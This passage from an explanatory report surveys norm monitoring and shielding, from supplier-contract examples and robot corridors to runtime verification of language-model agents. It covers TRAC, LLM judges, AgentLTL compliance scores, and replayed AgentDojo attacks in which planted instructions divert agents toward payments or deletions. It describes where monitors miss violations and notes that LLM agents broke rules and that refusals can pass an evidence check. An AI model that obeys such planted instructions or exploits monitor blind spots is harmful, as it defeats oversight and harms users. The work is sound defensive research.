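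| What arrives by the end of week 3 | Ideal norm: ten sound crates | Checkable by counting: ten crates | Checkable with a thermometer: ten crates, none warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sound crates | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Nine sound crates | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Ten spoiled crates, warm | Violated | Kept | Violated |
| Ten spoiled crates, cold | Violated | Kept | Kept |

The guarantee must hold in every system consistent with the known facts, not only the present one. Suppose every customer so far has telephoned the supplier just before paying. A monitor that records calls but not payments could use "the customer telephoned" as a substitute for "the customer paid", and it would make no mistakes until somebody telephoned without paying. Alechina and colleagues exclude substitutes that depend on such coincidences.

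An optimal approximation of a norm can still be useless. If the bank reports that a transfer took place but not the amount, the monitor can't confirm that the customer paid the full 100. The condition c⁻ is then "false", so the duty to deliver never arises under the new norm, and the supplier can deliver nothing without violating it. Finding the approximation can also take exponential time, and Alechina and colleagues give reasons to think that no method could avoid this in general.

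Their method avoids unfair accusations, but it can miss violations. A customer who cared more about spoiled goods might prefer a norm that missed none. But if the dock monitor only counts crates, that norm would have to treat every delivery as a violation, because any crate might be spoiled.

The change may also affect what agents do. Alechina and colleagues note that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. In one of their examples, a university requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. Software can hardly judge whether the feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assignment. A lecturer who only wanted to avoid a reminder could pass that check with worthless comments.

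### Inferring actions that nobody observed

Norms can't always be changed to match what a monitor can observe. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, point out that online marketplaces such as eBay can't rewrite trading laws for this purpose. Their method changes neither the norm nor the observers, and infers from the observed actions what else must have happened.

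Criado and Such give an example with three robots that move between six offices, labelled a to f. The norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. The monitor has the robots' starting positions, with robot 1 in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, while the other two move unseen. In the second step, a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from e to a in the first step. Robot 1 occupied office a when that step began, so robot 3 violated the norm. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor can determine which action broke the norm.

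Robot 2 could only have moved from d to a or e. Both offices were occupied, so it must have violated the norm, although the monitor can't tell which office it entered. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation. In their model every robot has to move at each step, so robot 2 had no permitted move. They say they aim to monitor norms, not to decide whether an agent is responsible for a violation, and that findings like this one can reveal problems in the design of a norm.

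The monitor can reconstruct the missing actions in two ways. Full reconstruction lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the observations, and accepts the actions that appear in all of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so Criado and Such also developed an approximate version that considers each agent's possible actions separately. They tested it in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table gives the percentage of all violations that the monitors detected:

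| Corridors with cameras | Using observed actions only | Identified with approximate reconstruction | Discovered in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was feasible only in small scenarios. In buildings with at most ten offices and five robots, it detected 68 per cent of violations when 40 per cent of corridors had cameras, compared with 32 per cent from observed actions alone. The approximate method did about as well in these buildings, but it detected fewer violations than full reconstruction in more complicated random scenarios with several norms and interdependent actions. When those scenarios had at most five agents and each action had a 40 per cent chance of being observed, full reconstruction detected 56 per cent of violations, the approximate method 45 per cent and the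 traditional monitor 32 per cent.

Like gray-box monitoring, this method depends on an accurate model, which here must list every action each agent can take. Criado and Such also assume that every action has a predictable effect and that only the agents' actions change the world. These assumptions suit robots in corridors better than a supplier. Even if the records showed that the supplier had only spoiled goods in stock, a monitor couldn't conclude that the ten crates it delivered were spoiled without ruling out that the supplier had bought fresh ones from a neighbour.

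### Paying agents to check one another

Observation also takes money or effort, which somebody has to provide. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes that agents check one another in return for tokens. Fines could pay for checking in some systems, but they are hard to collect when an agent can leave and rejoin under another name.

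One example is a website where agents publish content that must not be abusive or infringe copyright. In each round, a randomly chosen agent wants to post something and must pay one token to do so. Other agents may volunteer to check the post, and one volunteer is selected at random. If the checker finds a violation, the post never appears and the checker receives a reward. Tokens can only be used to pay for posting, so agents want to earn more only when they are running low.

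Suppose first that violations are accidental and that a fraction b of posts are bad. The reward for finding a bad post is 1/b tokens, so a check earns one token on average. If one post in five is bad, for example, the reward is five tokens. The total number of tokens must stay constant, because nobody would volunteer to check posts if everyone had plenty of tokens, and few agents could post if tokens were scarce. A posting agent therefore pays its token to another agent chosen at random, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward.

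Alechina and colleagues proved that this arrangement can catch every bad post if there are enough agents and they value future benefits almost as much as present ones. In the equilibrium that achieves this, all agents volunteer whenever their tokens fall below a threshold, and no agent could gain more than a negligible amount by acting differently. In another equilibrium, nobody volunteers, so the system's operator has to steer agents towards the better one, for instance by publishing the recommended strategy. The proof assumes that a check always detects a bad post and that others can verify the evidence in negligible time. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one.

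Alechina and colleagues conclude that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement if agents violate norms deliberately and benefit from it. Suppose checkers were rewarded for catching bad posts and caught every one. Agents would then stop submitting bad posts, and checkers would never earn a reward. Since checking takes effort, they would only pretend to check, and bad posts would become profitable again.

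The designer can, however, make deliberate violations as rare as they want. Suppose an acceptable post is worth 1 to its author, and a bad post is worth κ, where κ is greater than 1, unless a checker catches it, in which case it is worth nothing. If the system checks posts with probability 1 − 1/κ, a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth (1/κ) × κ = 1 on average, so agents have no reason to prefer either kind.

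The designer chooses a tolerable rate of bad submissions, β\*, and sets the reward at 1/β\* tokens. The system tracks the actual rate β and, when it drifts too far from the target, checks posts with probability

1 − β\*/(βκ)

For example, if κ is 2 and the target is 1 per cent, the system checks half of all posts and pays 100 tokens for each bad one that a checker finds. If the rate of bad posts rises to 2 per cent, the system checks 75 per cent of posts, and violations are no longer profitable. If the rate falls below the target, the system checks less often, which makes violations more attractive. The system has to allow some bad posts because checkers would otherwise have nothing to find.

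The method applies only to norms that prohibit single actions or the states they produce. A marketplace could use it to stop suppliers from posting false descriptions of their crates, if other suppliers could tell that a description was false. The method doesn't cover the delivery deadline, because that norm depends on an earlier payment and spans several weeks. Alechina and colleagues leave such conditional norms to future work.

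They also calculate when checking raises total utility. Let b be the fraction of posts that are bad, C the harm a bad post does to the system, and α the utility an agent loses by performing a check. When violations are accidental, the expected total utility per round is 1 − bC without checks and 1 − b − α with them, so checking raises the total if C is greater than 1 + α/b. If one post in five is bad and α is 0.1, each bad post must do more than 1.5 units of harm for checking to raise the total. The checkers' reports provide an estimate of b, but α and C have to come from another source.

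## What does a shield guarantee, and what must it know?

A shield is meant to prevent violations, whereas the methods described so far detect them afterward. It blocks or replaces any action after which a rule could no longer be guaranteed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) develops shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn high numerical rewards. The program tries bad actions before it learns to avoid them, so something outside it has to enforce any rule that must hold during learning.

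### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in four steps:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic and translates it into an automaton, a diagram of states that includes an error state for violations. The rule must be a safety property, so that every violation occurs at a definite point.
2. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment, which describes what can follow each action. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule and needs no probabilities, but it must include every relevant thing the environment might do.
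3. An algorithm combines the two into a game. At each step the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses an action, and the agent wins if the error state never occurs. The algorithm finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does.
4. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

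Suppose the supplier can make at most four crates a week and owes ten after three weeks. We can find the winning region by working backwards. The supplier needs ten crates in stock at the end of week 3, so it needs at least six at the end of week 2 and at least two at the end of week 1. It is safe only while

stock + 4 × weeks left ≥ 10

In week 1 the shield therefore blocks making fewer than two crates. What it blocks later depends on the stock:

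| Week | Stock at the start | What the shield blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Making fewer than 2 crates |
| 2 | 2 | Making fewer than 4 crates |
| 2 | 4 | Making fewer than 2 crates |
| 3 | 6 | Making fewer than 4 crates |
| 3 | 8 | Making fewer than 2 crates |

If the supplier did nothing in week 1, a monitor that used only the trace would still report "undecided", even though the supplier could no longer make ten crates in time. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge.

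The environment has no moves in this version of the game. Suppose instead that one crate might spoil at any time before delivery. Until that happens, stock plus four times the weeks left must be at least 11, so the shield blocks the supplier from making fewer than three crates in week 1. If two crates might spoil, the supplier has to make four every week. If three might spoil, the supplier is outside the winning region from the start, and no shield can guarantee delivery. These results are the same however likely the spoilage is.

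Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could make it overflow.

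A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, while a post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works for an agent that has finished learning, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. An agent trained with a post-posed shield may keep choosing unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them. The shield must therefore stay in place after training.

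Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. Correctness means the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. Both results depend on the model. If a flood stops production in week 3 and the model doesn't include floods, a supplier that made only permitted choices can still miss the deadline.

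### Permitted plans and good plans

The shield permits ten of the 125 ways to make between zero and four crates in each of three weeks, but it doesn't rank them. Making two, four and four crates keeps storage costs down, while making four, four and two leaves more time to recover from a breakdown. To choose between them, the supplier has to weigh storage costs against the risk of delay, and the customer might weigh them differently. In shielded learning, the rewards guide this choice.

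A shield can also enforce a plan when both parties would be better off cancelling it. Suppose the customer has paid 100 but then loses a contract of its own, so the ten crates are now worth only 40 to it. Making them would cost the supplier 60. If the supplier cancelled and refunded 50, the customer would have 50 in money instead of crates worth 40, and the supplier would keep 50 instead of earning 100 − 60 = 40. Both would be 10 better off than with delivery. The shield still blocks cancellation unless the designer wrote the rule to let the customer release the supplier.

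A shield thus requires more information than a trace check but less than a welfare evaluation. Its designer has to find out how many crates the supplier can make, but not what they are worth to anyone. To say who gained from a trade, a welfare evaluator also needs a particular baseline, such as the rival's offer of 90. The designer of a shield needs to know what could happen next, but doesn't have to decide which of those things would have happened.

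### When some risk is acceptable

If the supplier's machine has a small chance of breaking down permanently each week, no plan can guarantee ten crates. Some newer shields therefore accept a probability of violation up to a chosen threshold. They use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each action.

One approach applies the threshold to each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that calculates an action's risk as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds the threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield permits only the least risky ones. However, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. With a 5 per cent threshold, an agent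 may take ten independent 4 per cent risks, and the chance of at least one violation is then 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 per cent.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this problem has no perfect solution. No shield of the usual kind can keep the total risk below a threshold and also leave every safe policy unchanged. (A policy specifies how an agent acts in every situation.)

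Their proof uses a small example, adapted here to deliveries. A coin toss sends the driver down either the north road or the south road. Each road has a shortcut on which the crates are certain to be lost and a detour on which they are certain to arrive. The contract allows a probability of loss of at most 0.5. A driver who would take the shortcut only on the north road, or only on the south road, is within this limit, but a driver who would take it on both roads is certain to lose the crates.

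Suppose the driver is on the north road and chooses the shortcut. Whether the driver's policy is safe depends on what the driver would have done on the south road, and the shield has no information about that. A shield that permits the shortcut on both roads isn't safe, and one that blocks it on either road interferes with a driver whose policy was safe.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield is built by assuming the worst about the paths the agent didn't take, and an optimistic shield by assuming the best. In experiments, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as classical ones. Optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but their safety guarantee is weaker. A saturated shield is safe and can't permit any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield permits the shortcut only on the north road and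 another permits it only on the south road. The safety rule gives no reason to prefer either. Heck and colleagues move toward saturated shields step by step, using logs of earlier runs or data gathered while the shield is operating. The shields are safe at every step, but they may need a great deal of data before they permit much.

These methods assume that the designer has the correct probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier runs or a simulator to estimate a range for each probability. For example, if the supplier's machine broke down in 5 of the last 100 weeks, the pointwise error bound used earlier for on-time rates implies that the true probability could be as high as 19 per cent. A robust shield is built for the worst probabilities in these ranges. The ranges contain the true values with a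 chosen high confidence, and when they do, every policy that the shield permits is safe in the real environment. With more data, the ranges shrink and the shield becomes less restrictive. In experiments, shields built from single estimates sometimes failed to keep the agent safe.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions, that their shield permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the ranges. This is consistent with the result about the two roads because the agent gives their shield additional information, in effect telling it what would happen on the road not taken. The agent starts with a violation budget, and with each action it must declare how it will divide this budget among the possible next states. Before the coin toss, a driver with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the north road and 0 to the south road, which averages 0.5. The shield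 then permits the shortcut on the north road and blocks it on the south road.

### Shields for several agents

Suppose two suppliers deliver to a dock that can receive only one van in the morning but any number in the afternoon. A central shield could permit every combination except two morning deliveries. If each supplier has its own shield and they can't communicate, each shield can permit only deliveries that are safe whatever the other supplier does. Both suppliers then have to deliver in the afternoon, even if it would be best for one to come in the morning.

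Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use an example of this form in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They solve the problem with a contract that gives each agent its own obligation, chosen so that the obligations together imply the shared rule. If the second supplier's obligation is never to deliver in the morning, the first supplier's shield can permit morning deliveries. Agents may rely on each other's obligations, which could make the reasoning circular, so Adalat and colleagues check all the obligations together and accept them only if the local shields preserve every one. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in a fixed order, so that each could rely only on those before it.

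There may be several acceptable contracts, and the agents learn which one earns the highest team reward. Adalat and colleagues proved that this approach can recover the best safe policy if one of the available contracts can represent it. The method assumes that the agents cooperate and that each uses its assigned shield. Team reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Selecting a contract is therefore a welfare comparison based on preferences that the designer supplied as rewards. A contract that gives one supplier every morning slot could earn the highest team reward and still be worse for the other supplier than taking turns.

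Agents may also see too little of their surroundings to tell which actions are safe. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, designed shields for agents that can't communicate. Each local shield keeps track of all the situations consistent with what its agent has observed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If there are none, the shield fails. Yang and Yoshida tested agents that moved at random on small grids with obstacles, where each agent had a target and no two agents could occupy the same square. These are the results on a four-by-four grid with their less restrictive shield:

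| Agents | How many squares away an agent can see | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs with a shield failure | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not applicable | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | Not applicable | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
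| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The shield eliminated collisions, but it often failed when agents could see little. A more cautious shield had no collisions or failures in any test, but it often forced the agents to stay still, and all the agents reached their targets in at most 5.5 per cent of runs.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Suppose the crate contract also requires a supplier that misses the deadline to refund the 100 in week 4. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has broken another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order next.

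Shields use temporal logic, and researchers have disagreed about whether LTL can express norms. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016) showed that LTL can separate the runs that comply with a norm from those that violate it, in response to an argument that LTL cannot express norms. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) agrees, but also proves that no LTL operator can stand for "it is obligatory that". The negation of an obligation is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission, so if such an operator existed, a run that complied with an obligation would make both the formula and its negation true. A shield only needs a description of the compliant runs. If p is obligatory whenever q holds, these are the runs that satisfy □(q → p).

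This approach has difficulty with the refund. Neufeld and colleagues consider two definitions of compliance, and on each of them one of the two duties usually becomes redundant:

- Full compliance means that the agent breaks no duty. A supplier that never misses the deadline never owes a refund, so removing the refund clause makes no difference to which runs comply.
- Weak compliance also accepts runs in which the agent breaks a duty but fulfils the one that arises as a result. The supplier can then plan from the start to make no crates and refund the money, so removing the delivery duty makes no difference.

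A shield based on full compliance gives no guidance after a missed deadline, because the run has already violated the rule whether or not the supplier pays the refund. Weak compliance may suit a commercial contract in which the refund is an agreed alternative to delivery, but it doesn't suit moral duties. In a standard example, people ought not to kill, but if they do, they ought to kill gently. Under weak compliance, gentle killing would be acceptable.

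Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and takes them to market. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must negotiate with bandits by handing over its goods. Every route from its home leads through at least one dangerous area, so the merchant couldn't leave home under full compliance. Under weak compliance, its best route went through two dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one of them. Neufeld and colleagues chose these routes by hand from those that satisfied the formulas, because the software for building the shields was still under development.

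They also found that LTL formulas about states can misrepresent actions. In another version of the game, the merchant may not cut down a tree while carrying wood. The formula describes cutting as a change from being at a tree to being at cut wood. But the merchant can also make that change by walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood is already lying, so the formula forbids that harmless move too.

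### Supervisors and penalties

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes an alternative, a normative supervisor that works out the agent's duties again at every step. The supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which rules can have exceptions. For example, a driver may not proceed at a red light, except to turn right when it is safe. An automated theorem prover determines which actions comply, and the supervisor removes the others. If no action complies, the supervisor permits only those that violate the norms least.

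In the merchant game, the supervisor behaved as Neufeld and colleagues intended. It could apply the duty to avoid danger when the merchant had a way to do so, and still apply the duty to negotiate when danger was unavoidable.

The supervisor is easier to set up than a shield because it needs a labelling function but no model of the environment. However, it prevents only immediate violations. A supervised supplier could stay idle in weeks 1 and 2, because idling breaks no rule before the deadline. By week 3 it would be too late to make ten crates, and the supervisor could only choose the least bad action. A shield would have intervened in week 1. The theorem prover also adds a delay each time the agent has to act.

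A later method, presented in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), penalises violations instead of blocking actions. Each norm has its own LTL formula that describes a violation, and the agent loses reward whenever that formula becomes true. Because each norm has a separate penalty, a supplier that had already missed the deadline would still lose more reward by keeping the money. The method doesn't reward compliance because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm doesn't currently apply, so it could collect rewards by prolonging the run.

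*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applied this method to neural networks that learned to play Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player can earn points by eating ghosts. With one learning algorithm, applying the method to a rule against eating ghosts reduced violations from 3.7 to 0.009 per game and the average score from 1,490 to 869.

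In a harder test, the agent also had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, which conflicted with the first rule. After eating one, it had to stand still for a turn. The same algorithm never broke the rule about standing still. It ate 0.86 ghosts per game on average and failed to eat one in time in about 12 per cent of games. The agent had learned to perform a duty that arises only when another rule is broken, but penalties, unlike a shield, can't guarantee that it always will. The designers also had to search for penalties that balanced the conflicting rules. If the rules change, an agent that has learned them through rewards must be retrained from scratch, as Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues point out, whereas a supervisor only needs the new rules.

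## How reliable are trace checks on language-model agents?

In the games and grids where researchers tested shields and penalties, software can read from the game state whether an agent has eaten a ghost or hit an obstacle. For a language-model agent, a labelling function has to determine which statements are true from the agent's messages and tool calls. If the labels are wrong, the monitor can reach the wrong verdict even if its logic is correct.

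Some labels are much harder to assign than others, as two example rules from Alamdari and colleagues show. The first forbids a customer-service agent from shipping a product before the payment goes through. A payment system logs the payment, so the label "paid" needs no interpretation. The second requires the agent to greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before it says anything else. A text search can find the number, but deciding whether "Hi, what's the problem?" is a warm greeting takes judgment. Developers can use a person, a trained classifier or another language model for this, and the labeller may need to read the whole conversation.

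### What correct labels guarantee

Alamdari and colleagues call their method TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). At each step, it labels what the agent received and produced, then updates the rule by progression. They proved that TRAC is sound, meaning that its final verdicts are always correct, as long as the labelling function never assigns a false statement and never leaves out a relevant true one.

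The theorem doesn't cover imperfect labels, and one error can make the final verdict wrong. Suppose an agent must never be rude, and the labeller wrongly marks 2 per cent of polite messages as rude. If these errors are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of 50 polite messages as rude is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The monitor would then report a permanent violation by an agent that was polite throughout. For this reason, Alamdari and colleagues also built a version of TRAC that restarts the rule after each verdict and can count how often an agent seems to break it. A single mistaken label then distorts the result less, though it still affects the count.

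Another option is to include the degree of certainty in the verdict. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts, so that a component that only guesses cannot produce a definite refusal. In the paper's main example, an agent plans a medical evacuation flight that may not carry weapons. The manifest's cargo field contains only the word "cargo", and the ammunition appears in the free-text description. A monitor that read only the cargo field would miss the ammunition, while one that also interpreted the description would find it, but with less certainty than a logged event allows. The operator would then have to decide whether a presumed violation justifies stopping the flight.

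### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a language model, without using formulas, whether an agent kept a rule. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 80 computer-generated stories about a family at home and ten household norms, such as a ban on children entering crawl spaces. Three people judged each story, and the majority decision counted as the correct answer. GPT-4 agreed with it in 86 per cent of cases. It missed about half of the violations but raised a false alarm in only 4 per cent of the cases without one. These figures imply that about a fifth of cases were violations, so a judge that never reported any would have been right almost 80 per cent of the time.

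The people didn't always agree with one another either. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could have answered that a story gave too little information, but nobody did.

Alamdari and colleagues compared newer models with TRAC in three simulated environments:

- In Trucks, an agent planned the delivery of 20 packages under rules such as "deliver package 2 before package 1".
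- In TextWorld, it prepared a meal and had to examine any item in the step after taking it.
- In ScienceWorld, it carried out a task with a thermometer, and whenever it opened a door it had to go through it in the next step.

Several language models acted as the agents and sometimes broke the rules they had been given. The researchers then gave the logs to different auditors. Some were language models that received the log and the rules in English, in some cases with examples of compliance and violation. Others received the examples together with the correct labels for every step. In TRAC, a language model supplied only the labels, and the formulas used them to check whether the agent had followed the rules.

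The researchers scored each auditor by F1, which combines precision (the share of its findings that are correct) with recall (the share of the true findings that it made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor that finds half of what it should and makes no false reports has an F1 of 0.67. Over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest scores in all three environments. Even with a small model as labeller, it did better than the largest models as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble with the order and timing of events as well as recognising them.

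This comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers were TRAC's own verdicts on perfect labels. A judge lost points whenever it interpreted an English rule differently from the formula. The scores therefore measure how well each auditor reproduced the formal verdict, not whether the formula captured what the rule's author meant. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

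The labels were 98 to 99 per cent accurate in ScienceWorld and 87 to 99 per cent accurate in TextWorld, depending on the model. In Trucks they were only 77 to 79 per cent accurate, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

To find out what makes rules hard for judges to check, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs with entries such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Labelling these entries is trivial, so any errors come from reasoning about time. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time. A simple rule required one event to happen at some point after another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at larger distances. The most capable models stayed accurate on this rule at distances of up to 1,000 steps. On a complex rule with many alternative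 sequences, the accuracy of the most capable models also fell as the distance grew.

Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from one to 20. Smaller models got worse even on simple rules, and the most capable ones got worse on complex rules. Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula reliably helped.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found the same pattern in logs from agents that write software. It compared the majority decision of three people on each of 200 samples with the decisions of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models agreed strongly with the people on narrow checks, such as those for file reading and resource exhaustion. They had more difficulty judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this requires tracking every action in a long log.

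Researchers can measure a labeller's errors before relying on it. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a procedure in which people first label a sample of traces, and the researchers check how closely their labels agree. The researchers then compare a language model's labels with the human ones. They finalize the model's instructions and use it on the full set of traces only after this comparison.

### Stepping in during a run

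Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to prevent violations. Before an agent acts, their monitor generates several possible continuations and estimates the probability of a violation within the next three steps. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the monitor can intervene in one of three ways. It can generate five alternative outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add a reminder to the agent's instructions, using progression to determine what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Or it can hand the next step to a copy of the model whose only instructions are to follow the rules, rather than to complete the task.

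In 40 runs for each method and environment, every model broke fewer rules with at least one of these interventions, and the agents performed their tasks about as well as before. Unlike a shield, this monitor has no model of everything that could happen next, so it offers no guarantee. It will fail to predict any violation that does not appear in the continuations it samples.

*AgentLTL* avoids most of the labelling problem because its rules refer mostly to logged tool calls. It gives each rule a weight and calculates a compliance score:

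C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules / total weight of all rules)

Suppose a supplier's agent must take payment before it delivers (weight 3), deliver ten crates (weight 2) and send a receipt (weight 1). An agent that only fails to send the receipt scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. One that delivers before payment but does everything else scores 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The designer chooses the weights, so two designers can give the same trace different scores.

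The researchers tested seven models on twelve kinds of workflow, some of which needed up to 50 tool calls. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline setting, the software only scored the finished trace. Under "block-and-warn", it blocked a call that would break a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

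| Model | Compliance, baseline | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% |
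| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of the seven models, and the other two already had the highest baseline scores. Soft-block lowered the scores of three models, because an agent whose run has ended can no longer make up for its mistakes. *AgentLTL* adds that stopping a real agent in the middle of a transaction may itself do harm. If the software stops a supplier's agent for a mistake it makes after charging the customer, the customer has paid for crates that nobody ships.

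The software could check rules about what must eventually happen, such as that every search must lead to a citation, only after the run was over. There was no violating call to block, so it could only record an omission in the final score.

The last column of the table shows that an agent's compliance doesn't always match its accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually found the right answer but often made its calls in the wrong order, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure more closely but was wrong more than half the time.

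The score can also serve as a training signal. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based half on compliance, a quarter on the correct answer and a quarter on similarity to a reference trace. On two kinds of workflow left out of training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and correct answers rose from 8 to 46 per cent. Since the reward had three parts, the experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the compliance score. It also used only one model and artificial arithmetic tools, so larger models with real tools may respond differently.

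A further experiment shows that an exact rule can miss its purpose. Models answered questions about software, and the rule required every file name, identifier and number in an answer to appear in a tool's output. This was meant to catch answers that a model had recalled or invented instead of looking up. But a refusal that names nothing also passes. When the researchers told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but most of the additional ones were refusals. About 21 per cent of answers had support in the trace when judged by the rule, compared with 6 per cent when a language model judged whether the trace supported every claim.

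### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules on traces that other researchers had published. Most of the traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers try to divert them with planted instructions. Each of the study's five general rules required approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending information out.

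In runs with GPT-4o, at least one rule raised an alarm in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70 per cent) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29 per cent). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their alarm rate is wide, from 22 to 38 per cent.

The formal part of the check worked well. On a separate set of 483 attacks, four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, raised alarms in the same 347 cases. The false alarms arose mainly because the AgentDojo traces contained no approvals. The user sends one message at the start of each run and the agent then works alone, so the user never gets to approve anything. A rule against paying without approval therefore prohibits every payment. In the banking tasks, where agents often have to move money, the check raised alarms in 97 per cent of successful attacks and 79 per cent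 of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues note that using a simple list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

The traces had no timestamps either, so rules with time limits were impossible to test on them.

Approvals are more common where the user takes part in the conversation. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 1,039 of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, the user gave permission before the agent changed any data. These conversations contain no labelled attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the rules would have caught.

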